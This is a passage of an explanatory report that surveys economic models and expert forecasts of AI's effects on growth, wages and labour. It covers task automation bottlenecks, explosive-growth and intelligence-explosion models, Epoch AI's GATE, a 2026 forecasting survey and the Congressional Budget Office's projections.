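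None of these percentages measures the whole effect of AI, because the trend doesn't show what growth would be without AI. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) suggested that growth might slow without AI because new ideas are getting harder to find, and that AI could be what keeps it at 2 percent. In that case, AI might have contributed a good deal to growth even if the economy is exactly on trend in 2040.

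In the model, workers' share of income depends on whether machines eventually do every task. If they do, the capital share rises to 100 percent. If people keep even 3 percent of tasks, the capital share falls towards zero, because nearly all income goes to the workers who do the only work that remains scarce. In the middle case it settles at around 36 percent, close to its historical average. These outcomes would have very different effects on a government that depends on payroll taxes, although in the slow version they would not diverge for most of a century. Jones applies the same logic to individual occupations. Radiologists do more than read scans, and there are now more of them, on higher pay, than in 2016, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton advised against training new ones. Jones expects Uber drivers to do worse, because AI can take over the whole job.

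### How long the bottlenecks will last

Jones and Tonetti accept that growth could explode once machines do every task. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, agree that bottlenecks concentrate the gains near the end, when the last tasks are automated. In the worked example with unlimited productivity, automating the first 5 percent of spending raises output by 5 percent, while going from 90 to 95 percent doubles it. Erdil and Besiroglu rank slow automation "among the more compelling reasons" to doubt explosive growth, but still think it is unlikely to prevent such growth, so they and Jones and Tonetti disagree mostly about when it would happen.

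One objection is that the past may be a poor guide to how fast AI will reach the remaining tasks. In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this change. If the pace held steady at 1.7 percent a year, people would still do 14 percent of tasks in 2040. At the computer industry's pace of 4.2 percent, they would do 9 percent. Bayesian Investor expects people to do almost none of the tasks that growth requires by then, and forecasts growth of at least 30 percent.

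The computer-industry version is a partial answer because it shows what happens if automation breaks with the past, but its pace of automation still comes from history. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, doubts that the equation for research will still hold with AI, which may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. However, the economy-wide automation rate has slowed slightly since 2000, despite the internet and the smartphone. This supports extrapolating from the past, to the extent that ChatGPT's grades are reliable.

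The disagreement about physical work is mainly about robots. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that they expect people to perform for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth depends on, because robots' software can now learn and the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering. The post cites research on robot dexterity and METR's trend for software tasks, but it assumes that the trend extends to physical work. In the San Francisco talk, Jones himself described AI designing better robots that then do physical work, and said he could not see why this had to fail at any point. In his May slides, he gave self-driving cars as a reason for patience, more than twenty years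 after the US defence agency DARPA held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

Growth would still face limits even with capable robots. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the next constraints, and Conversable Economist points out that AI creates no land or natural resources. The model includes only workers and capital, so its explosive growth paths omit these limits and probably overstate growth after full automation.

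Firms can also reorganise production around whatever has become cheap. Coey notes that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at all tasks together, whereas firms have a strong incentive to aim their research at the bottleneck. In the model, each task is also done either by people or by machines, but many people work alongside AI. If AI makes an electrician faster, the slow task speeds up before anyone automates it.

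Jones and Tonetti's model allows for new ways of doing an old task. Farmers have tilled soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor, and the model treats each method as a gain in productivity at tilling. It doesn't allow firms to drop a task, as a restaurant does when it closes its dining room and sells takeaway meals. If many firms can do that, the elasticity is effectively higher, and the gain from automating cognitive work rises from 18 percent towards the tripling found at an elasticity of 0.75. Jones and Tonetti considered a version with new products and new tasks, which they report gave many of the same predictions, and left it for future research. Jones also replies that reorganisation takes decades, as it did when factories adopted electricity.

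Coey also proposes counting AI systems as a separate kind of worker whose numbers grow with investment, which would directly relieve the shortage of human labour. He did not model any of these changes, so how many years they would take off the projections is unknown.

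## Models in which AI makes growth explode

In standard growth theory, labour is the one input that firms cannot manufacture. They can turn this year's output into more machines, but the workforce grows only as fast as the population, and an extra machine adds little when nobody is free to run it. Output per person in rich countries has therefore risen by about 2 percent a year, the rate at which technology has made workers more productive. If AI could replace workers in every task, firms could add labour whenever it was profitable, and population growth would no longer limit how fast the economy grows.

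*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveys the models that start from this idea. In the simplest one, machines can do everything people do, including building more machines. Suppose each machine produces half its own value in a year, a tenth of all machines wear out annually, and their owners reinvest 56 percent of output. Output then grows by 18 percent a year (0.5 × 0.56 − 0.10). These values come from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), which uses them for an economy after full automation. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, co-wrote both papers and later worked on Anthropic's scenarios.

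Growth of 18 percent a year would double output about every four years, but the rate would stay constant and fall short of the 30 percent that many economists call explosive. Growth would keep accelerating only if the machines also improved. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone is enough to raise growth dramatically, but automating research alone may not be.

### How research produces growth

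Most of these models use an equation for the production of ideas that Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of technology = θ × (research input)^λ × (level of technology)^(−β)

Here θ is the general productivity of research. If λ is below one, researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If β is above zero, ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues showed in 2020 that ideas have become harder to find in many fields. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated β at about 3, so technology grows only a third as fast as research input.

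As long as people do the research, growth therefore depends on an ever larger number of researchers. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out in 2019 what changes if machines do part of it. Better technology raises output, some of the output buys more machines, and the machines do more research. In Korinek and Suh's version, output becomes infinite in finite time once

(share of research tasks that machines can do) / (β × share of production tasks that only people can do) > 1

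For growth to explode with β at 3, the human share of production would have to fall below a sixth if half of research is automated, or below a third if all of it is. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, which leaves out weak links, so the real thresholds are probably lower.

### When AI improves AI

The research feedback loop is most direct in AI research itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how better AI systems enlarge the workforce that develops their successors.

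Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on r, the number of times AI efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Efficiency here means how much research AI systems get done on a given stock of chips. Suppose AI does all the research, with no duplicated effort and no new chips. At r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.78 times as much research as the last (2 to the power of 1/1.2). But the AI systems now work twice as fast, so the doubling takes 0.89 times as long, and the loop speeds up. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research and 1.35 times as long, so the loop fades.

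| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |

At r = 1.2, efficiency would become infinite after about nine years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines an intelligence explosion strictly, as capabilities becoming infinite in finite time. Duplicated effort among AI systems would bring both multipliers closer to one.

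Economists estimate r by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research input. They have reasonable data on efficiency. Several studies find that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. Research input is harder to define. Suppose efficiency doubles every year. If the input is the number of researchers, and this doubles every two years, r is 2. If the input is the computing power used in experiments, and this doubles every six months, as the computing power used in the largest training runs did, r is 0.5. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in a 2025 analysis for the research organisation Forethought, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which is too wide to tell whether the loop would speed up or fade. r also cannot stay high for ever, since software must eventually approach some limit.

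The calculation also treats a faster AI system as equivalent to more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, lead author of the papers on OpenAI's first two GPT models. Its model therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If the objection is right, measuring efficiency alone cannot settle the question.

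### Feedback across fields of research

Progress in one field also helps others. Better AI systems can help design chips, and better chips let more AI systems run. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these links together with an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the combined loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

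A simplified calculation shows how AI could make progress accelerate by doing even a small share of chip research. Suppose r is 0.8 for AI software, so the loop would fade if software were the only field. For chips, Bloom and colleagues' data imply an r of about 5, because transistor density rose by about 35 percent a year while research effort rose by about 7 percent. If AI does 5 percent of chip research, and the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is one, chips add 0.25 (5 × 0.05). The total of 1.05 is just enough for progress to accelerate, provided that factories can produce the new chips as fast as AI helps design them.

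Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. In the simulation, when AI does all software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. They report that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's projections from historical trends are a reason to doubt that AI will take over tasks that quickly. The six years start only when AI reaches the initial level of automation, so the simulation does not give a calendar date for infinite growth.

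Simulations by RAND, a policy research organisation, give much smaller effects. They compare a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it can replace them completely. Full replacement adds 3.8 percentage points to annual growth on average, and 2.6 at the median. RAND presents these results as an upper bound on the economic gains, because the simulations assume that advanced AI is safe and that firms deploy it successfully.

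### GATE

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has built a model of the whole chain from spending on chips to economic growth. The model, *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, has three modules, and anyone can run it online with their own inputs.

The compute module converts money into computing power. Its benchmark is Nvidia's H100 chip, which cost about $30,000 and gives roughly 10^18 calculations a year per dollar. Money can buy more chips, research into better chip designs, which help only new chips, or research into better software, which also improves every chip already installed. Both kinds of research follow the idea-production equation, with progress slowing as efficiency nears a ceiling. Rapid building is expensive, partly because a chip factory takes around two years to start production. About 30 percent of the hardware wears out or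 becomes obsolete each year.

The automation module converts computing power into work. Training a larger model lets AI do more kinds of tasks, and running more copies adds "digital workers" for the tasks it can already do. Developers can substitute one for the other within limits. In one of the paper's examples, using 100 times as much computing power to run a model has the same effect as making its training run ten times larger.

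In a 2023 report on the speed of AI progress, Davidson introduced the FLOP gap, named after the floating-point operations used to measure computation. It is the ratio of the computing power at which AI can do every task to the computing power at which it begins to affect the economy significantly. If the ratio is 100,000, each tenfold increase in computing power automates another fifth of the tasks that people did at the start. A smaller gap makes automation more abrupt. Davidson's median estimate was about three years from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them.

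GATE's production module combines people, digital workers, ordinary capital and natural resources. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so weak links limit output less than they do in Jones and Tonetti's model, where it is 0.3. An imaginary planner chooses how much output to reinvest in AI so that people can consume as much as possible over time. GATE holds TFP fixed, so AI makes no discoveries outside its own field, and the extra growth comes from more digital workers and capital.

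The main results are in Potlogea and Ho's post *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025). With the default inputs, world growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent a year once AI can do between 50 and 70 percent of them. The speed of the gains partly explains why these rates look hard to reconcile with the modest gains from partial automation in Jones and Tonetti's paper. At GATE's elasticity, unlimited AI labour on 30 percent of tasks would multiply the economy's total labour input by about 2.5 if displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. If capital kept pace, that gain would mean growth of 20 percent a year if spread over five years, or 3 percent a year over thirty.

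Growth in GATE rises so quickly because of investment. The model's planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, because AI could eventually do work that employers pay about $50 trillion a year for. Growth then reaches 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that extremely unlikely, and the hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode on the model, wrote that it had them "practically falling out of our chairs".

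Potlogea and Ho then added three frictions to make the results more realistic. AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never get beyond 30 percent of tasks, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. When AI can do 40 percent of tasks, growth is still 12 percent, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew in their best years, and it still becomes explosive around full automation. Investment falls, but with the first two frictions in place, the planner still spends 15 percent of world output on AI at the start.

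Potlogea and Ho take the gap between the planner's spending and actual spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. The gap alone isn't enough to choose between these explanations, because the planner's spending is an ideal rather than a prediction of what companies will do. But it does rule out GATE's default dates, because the model's growth in 2027 depends on the planner's spending, and the five largest American investors spent a little over $400 billion in 2025, less than 2 percent of what the planner would have spent.

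In *GATE* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the model, Epoch AI reports modeled growth during automation of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent. It advises against reading the results as precise predictions, partly because AI in the model can replace workers at physical tasks without any robots. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI adds that the outputs are not its own forecasts and that some strange results may be numerical errors. Under the definitions used here, the outputs are scenarios.

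Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, expected it to "make a real impact". Some AI researchers consider it too conservative, because AI in the model cannot rapidly improve its own software unless the whole economy also grows at absurd rates, above 1,000 percent a year. Potlogea and Ho settle on moderate confidence that growth above 30 percent is possible this century, and think it is a mistake to put the chance below 1 percent or above 99 percent.

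### What happens to wages

In Korinek and Suh's model, output can explode while wages fall. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines take over the easiest ones first. Each round of automation raises output, which makes the remaining human work more valuable, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which makes their work less valuable. Wages rise while the first effect is larger, then fall once the second outweighs it.

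In one of their examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and the elasticity between tasks is 0.2. Wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks. They then fall by about 85 percent before machines can do 91 percent of tasks. By then, so few tasks still require people that some workers have to compete with machines, and a worker can earn no more than it would cost to have a machine do the same job.

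Those figures assume a fixed amount of capital. If firms keep building machines, labour becomes scarce again and wages recover, so the outcome depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. Suppose machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. With Korinek and Suh's standard inputs, faster automation raises long-run wage growth as long as that fraction is below 9 percent. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 percent, investment cannot keep up and wages collapse. The historical rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate, 1.7 percent, is far below both limits.

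Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. The two in which machines eventually do everything are based on Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 guess that artificial general intelligence was 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of remaining human tasks a year | Grow roughly in step with output, at about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Complete after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
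| Aggressive AGI | Complete after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Very fast at first, but never complete | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

Their inputs imply that wages fall to roughly a third of their starting level in the collapse. In the two AGI scenarios, wages then stay there while output grows by 18 percent a year. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) concludes from the contrast between the four scenarios that economic policy must be able to adapt as events unfold.

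Wages could start growing again if AI also speeds up research, because new technology would make workers as well as machines more productive. But when scarce natural resources such as land or minerals earn 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, because the resource limits how much capital is worth building. Society could also reserve some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. Korinek and Suh calculate that a government could keep wages growing by slowing automation from year 14 of the baseline scenario. This would reduce output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy would forgo almost all the output it could have produced.

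In an extension of the model where workers have different skill levels, those who can still do what machines cannot might earn more and more, while a growing majority earn only what it would cost to have a machine do their work.

Trammell and Korinek are less certain that wages would fall. They compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the robots have the same skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once there is enough equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, existing workers gain as a group, although those in the most similar jobs may lose. But wages can fall if investors move money from the equipment people use into robots. Some demand for human work may survive full automation, such as in childcare, sport and religious services, where customers may care that a person is doing it.

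### Energy, experiments, regulation and demand

An economy growing at 30 percent a year would need a great deal of energy and raw material. Trammell and Korinek reply that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income and that this share is not noticeably rising. Even if the share were 5 percent, full automation would raise the steady growth rate more than tenfold. If technology improved by 1 percent a year, output would grow by 20 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent, though growth would not accelerate further. They also point out that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the ground. If energy use rose in step with output, growth of 30 percent a year would use up that margin in a little over thirty years. Growth could also be limited by how quickly companies can build power stations and grid connections, which GATE does not model separately.

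AI research also requires experiments, which take computing power and data. If experiments make up half of research spending and the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited AI researchers could at most double the pace of research, just as an infinitely fast kitchen could at most double the restaurant's output. A study cited in *GATE* finds that delays in moving data between chips could also severely restrict training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations, however many chips a company owns.

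One reply is that more efficient software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Another, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes, is that a growing economy can pay for more computing power and data. These replies are fairly convincing for AI research but much less so for medicine, where neither can shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

Regulation could also hold growth back. *On Not Feeling the AGI*, a commentary on GATE, argues that because the model leaves out regulatory, legal and social frictions, it is of little use to anyone who wants to know what to expect if growth does not take off. Epoch AI's paper acknowledges that laws could prevent AI from taking over the work of lawyers or judges.

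The effect of such laws would depend on whether other workers could move into the protected jobs. Suppose the law reserved a tenth of all tasks for people and AI did the rest in unlimited quantity. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, total labour input would level off at 2.7 times its old level if nobody could move, and at 27 times if everyone could. Such laws would therefore cap growth eventually, but they might allow a very large expansion first.

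In these models, a collapse in wages doesn't leave output unsold, because the income that workers lose goes to the owners of capital, who spend it or invest it in more machines. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mainly off capital tend to save more of their income than people who live off wages. Higher saving speeds up growth in the models because every dollar saved pays for new capital. In a real economy, owners might invest less if they doubted that anyone would buy the extra goods. Because GATE and the model by Korinek and Suh treat the population as a single household that owns all the capital, neither can show a slump caused by too little spending.

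## A survey of economists, AI company staff and forecasters

The results of the models described above differ by a factor of hundreds, and each result depends on its model's assumptions. Someone planning a budget needs to know how likely those assumptions are. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public on this question. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago issued the study in March 2026 as Working Paper 2026-07. Seven of its fifteen authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. Two others, Philip Trammell and Basil Halperin, have worked on models of explosive growth.

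The median respondent expects the US economy to grow by about 2.5 percent a year up to 2030, slightly more than most official forecasts. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects growth of around 4 percent by the late 2040s. Every group's median is far below 30 percent.

### Who took part and what they answered

The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and 147 of them, about 3 percent, finished the survey. After removing people who did not meet their criteria, they had 69 economists, 27 AI company employees and 25 AI policy researchers. They added 38 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public.

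Most of the economists had published on AI, growth or technology, or worked in a leading department. The researchers also invited Nobel laureates and other well-known economists, but only two of them are in the final sample. The company employees were chosen at random from research and engineering staff at leading AI developers and well-funded start-ups, and the policy researchers came from US think tanks.

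The survey took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour and superforecasters $60, while members of the public received a flat $30 or $40. The researchers also offered prizes of $100 to $500 for the best written explanations, but none for accuracy. Nobody can score the main forecasts before 2030.

Participants forecast average growth from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, and again from 2045 to 2050. For the main outcomes they gave a median and a range, with a 10 percent chance of a result below it and a 10 percent chance of one above it. They then answered again under three assumptions about what AI can do at the end of 2030:

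- **Slow progress.** AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It writes good literature reviews but rarely finds new solutions to hard problems.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days and can draft a publishable novel. Robotaxis can go wherever a human driver can.
- **Rapid progress.** No freelance programmer can outperform AI, which can also compress years of research into months or days and run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots do housework faster than most people.

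A capability counts only if AI is about as cheap and reliable as a human professional. The descriptions don't specify how many firms use AI. For each description, participants also gave the probability that a panel of experts, looking back from the end of 2030, would choose it most often as the best match.

### The forecasts

The "AI experts" in the table are the company employees and policy researchers combined. All figures are medians except those in the first row, which are averages.

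| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| – if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| – if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
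| – if progress is rapid | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth, 2050 | 75% | 75% | 74.5% | 75% |
| – if progress is rapid | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect growth of 2.0 percent a year in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. The economists' forecast of 2.5 percent is higher than eight of the nine such forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for the late 2020s. But it is barely above the 2.4 percent average of the past five years, even though the same economists put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress at 61 percent.

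The reason they gave most often was slow adoption, and they cited electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. Others expected an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars to offset some of AI's benefits, or thought shortages of power and chips would delay those benefits.

If AI progresses rapidly, the economists expect the economy to be 25 percent larger in 2050 than they otherwise forecast. They expect the median household's income to be only 7 percent higher, at $100,000 instead of about $93,000, so most of the extra output would not go to typical households. They also expect the labour share of the non-farm business sector to fall from 55 to 45 percent, and the richest tenth of households to hold 80 percent of US wealth, up from 71 percent in 2023. The richest tenth last held 80 percent in 1939, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting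 Research Institute's summary of the study.

Labour force participation is the share of people over 15 who have a job or are looking for one. It stood at 62.6 percent in January 2025, and the US Congressional Budget Office expects about 62 percent in 2050. The median economist expects 58.3 percent, or 55 percent if AI progresses rapidly. Yet the economists expect unemployment to reach only 6 percent in the rapid case, so they seem to expect people who lose their jobs to stop looking for work.

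Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI in that case. With slow progress, participation falls to 59.2 percent, which they attribute to ageing and other trends. The remaining 4.2-point gap, applied to 270 million adults, gives about 11 million people, which they round down.

This estimate depends on how the researchers weighted the answers. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to experienced and North American respondents. One economist received 6 percent of the total weight. The adjustment lowered the forecast for participation with rapid progress from 58 to 55 percent, and the forecast for growth in the late 2040s from 4 to 3.5 percent. Both the weighted and unweighted forecasts are imprecise because there were only about 60 usable answers.

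The economists' policy preferences don't follow directly from their forecasts. They expected a federal job guarantee to raise participation more than any of the other five policies in the survey, but only 14 percent supported it, compared with 57 percent of the public. Their favourite policy was retraining workers in industries at high risk of automation, which 72 percent supported.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about the economy

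Two people can forecast different growth rates because they disagree about how capable AI will become or about the economic effects of capable AI. A conditional forecast, which states what someone expects if a given condition holds, makes it possible to tell these disagreements apart.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A sees a 40 percent chance of rapid AI progress and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it doesn't, a weighted average of 4.4 percent. Forecaster B sees a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent with it and 2.4 percent without it, a weighted average of 2.8 percent. If B accepted A's probability and changed nothing else, B's forecast would rise to 3.8 percent. Most of the gap between their forecasts therefore comes from disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is.

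Among the real economists, by contrast, disagreement about growth under the same AI scenario produced 16 percent of the total spread in their forecasts for 2030, and disagreement about the chance of rapid progress produced 0.3 percent. For participation in 2050, the figures were 40 and 0.2 percent. Nearly all the remaining spread came from each person's own uncertainty.

Economists' median forecast for growth up to 2030 is 2.0 percent with slow AI progress, 2.6 percent with moderate progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress. A quarter of them put the chance of slow progress at 17 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 60 percent or more. Moving those 43 percentage points of probability from slow to moderate progress would raise expected growth by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Even when they all assume rapid progress, the middle half of their forecasts runs from 2.9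 to 4.5 percent.

This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who wrote in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". They could both be right about different people. In this survey, disagreement about capability explains little of the spread in forecasts because most respondents expect even very capable AI to have moderate effects. For someone who expects growth of 20 percent after rapid progress and 2.5 percent otherwise, raising the chance of rapid progress from 10 to 40 percent adds more than 5 percentage points to the forecast. People who build explosive-growth models are closer to that position.

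The researchers acknowledge that people may have pictured different systems under the same description, such as very good software with clumsy robots. The dates are a bigger problem. The descriptions apply to the end of 2030, almost a year after the first growth period ends. By the second period, AI could have reached the "rapid" level whatever happened before 2030. One economist wrote, "I expect all scenarios to converge in terms of AI capability." Two people who agree about AI in 2030 but disagree about AI in 2045 would count in the survey as disagreeing about the economy.

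The survey is good evidence that economists' different expectations about AI in 2030 explain little of the spread in their economic forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about the longer run. If the finding holds, knowing in advance how good the next models are would resolve less of the disagreement than data on how firms use them and what happens to their staff.

### Whether company staff know something others do not

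The AI experts were hardly more confident of rapid progress than the economists were, but the two groups differed much more about its economic effects. In the rapid case, the AI experts expected growth of 5.3 percent in the late 2040s, compared with the economists' 3.5 percent. They also expected unemployment of 8 percent rather than 6, and a labour share of 40 percent rather than 45. Despite expecting faster growth, they forecast a lower median household income than the economists did, at $95,000.

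The results do not show that insiders have seen evidence of larger effects, because nearly half of this group works at think tanks, and most of the published results do not separate them from the company employees. About 2,200 invitations to company staff produced only 30 completed surveys. Those 30 may be unusual, since people who think AI will soon transform everything may be less willing to spend a working day on a questionnaire. They were also researchers and engineers, who may never see their employer's data on how customers use its products.

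Their answers are also much milder than some public warnings from the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. The median AI expert expected 8 percent unemployment in 2050, even with rapid AI progress. Either Amodei's view is uncommon among people who work on AI, or the survey did not reach those who share it.

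### What the medians leave out

A median does not reflect how extreme the most extreme answers are. One economist, who put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 10 percent or more, gave a growth range of −100 to 20 percent. The median low end among economists was 0.4 percent. A quarter of the AI experts expected growth of at least 10 percent in the late 2040s if progress is rapid.

Hardly any superforecasters gave a forecast close to the group's median of 54.6 percent for participation in 2050 after rapid progress. The median was 30 percent among the ten who expected growth of at least 5 percent up to 2030 in the rapid case, and 59 percent among the other 22.

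Karger and colleagues also averaged the economists' full ranges, which keeps the extremes. This gives about a 14 percent chance that participation falls below 45 percent by 2050 if progress is rapid. Since the economists give rapid progress a 14 percent chance, the overall chance of both happening is about 2 percent. A pension fund or treasury might want to prepare for a 2 percent chance of losing more than a quarter of the workforce, but the median doesn't show that risk.

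Other features of the survey may have moved forecasts closer to historical growth rates. The forecasting page prominently displayed a graph of historical data, and the researchers suggest that people may have relied on it too much. They also asked experts to reconsider forecasts of explosive growth, above 30 percent, although anyone could keep their answer. Together, this and the other consistency checks lowered the medians for rapid progress by at most half a percentage point, so they cannot explain why those medians are so far below 30 percent.

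### The forecasters' record

Superforecasters earned the title mainly on geopolitical questions, in a tournament that ranked them year by year. Their results show skill at judging events with plenty of precedents. Nobody has a record of forecasting an economy in which machines outperform people at most tasks, because no such economy has existed. It will be more than two decades before anyone can score a forecast for 2050.

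Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, and the early signs suggest that many participants were too cautious. When the survey began, the best result on METR's measure was for software tasks that take a person a little over two hours. As of late 2026, AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. AI has therefore passed the survey's description of slow progress in research four years early, and has at least come close to passing it in programming. The economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance and the superforecasters gave it 45 percent. These forecasts could still turn out to be right, because the descriptions also cover robots and self-driving cars, and a panel in 2030 will choose the one that fits best overall.

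The institute put a shorter version of the questions to a separate group, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in February 2026. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey, and slow progress 25 percent instead of 40. Their median growth forecast up to 2030 was still 2.5 percent. This fits the finding that views about AI progress have little influence on economists' growth forecasts, although the two groups contain different people, so the results don't prove that anyone changed their mind.

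The panel also included 51 computer scientists, who expected larger effects than the economists. Assuming rapid progress, their median forecast for the late 2040s was 5.5 percent growth, with participation down to 50 percent. In a later round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, forecasters linked rapid progress to a doubling of growth in advanced economies and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. Many doubted that people would be more satisfied with their lives.

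Short summaries of such surveys can mislead. When the institute published forecasts of when AI would overtake superforecasters at forecasting, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the full report told "a very different story" from the blog post about it. Good Judgment awards the superforecaster title, so it has a stake in how superforecasters compare with AI.

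Other surveys are harder to compare with this one. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about AI's abilities rather than the economy, and the median forecast for when AI would outperform people at every task was 2047. The Clark Center, which regularly polls leading US economists, asked them whether AI would substantially raise growth or unemployment over ten years. Most agreed that productivity would rise but were unsure by how much.

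The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare the groups' accuracy as results come in. The first results will arrive well before 2030, because participants also forecast US growth during 2026 and the highest-earning AI company's annual recurring revenue at the end of December.

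## How governments use projections, and what they lack

Budget offices have to estimate AI's economic effects long before anyone can check the forecasts' accuracy. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects the US economy and the federal budget for the next ten years, and in less detail for the next thirty. Members of Congress judge tax cuts and new benefits against those projections, so a small change in assumed growth can affect whether a bill looks affordable.

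### AI in the official projections

In January 2026, CBO (2026) listed generative AI among the forces that would support growth in 2027 and 2028. A month later it quantified the effect. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, CBO assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth until 2036. Fortune (2026) reported that output would then be 1 percent higher than without AI. The assumption applies to total factor productivity in the business sector, which is about three quarters of the economy, so ten years of added growth would directly raise output by about 0.75 percent. Extra investment can account for the rest of the 1 percent.

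CBO's estimate is near the low end of Acemoglu's range for GDP and has little effect on CBO's overall forecast. CBO expects the economy to grow by 1.8 percent a year through 2036, partly because lower immigration is slowing the growth of the workforce. The Trump administration expects 3.0 percent. After ten years, the economy would be 12 percent larger at the administration's rate than at CBO's.

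Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of CBO, would assume a bigger boost from AI than the agency does, though he doubts anybody can know its size, according to Columbia Gorge News. CBO's current director, Phillip Swagel, said in October that the projections due in early 2027 would incorporate the agency's views on AI and show stronger growth. He also warned that it's "probably not plausible" that a strong economy alone can steady the debt (Ma, 2026).

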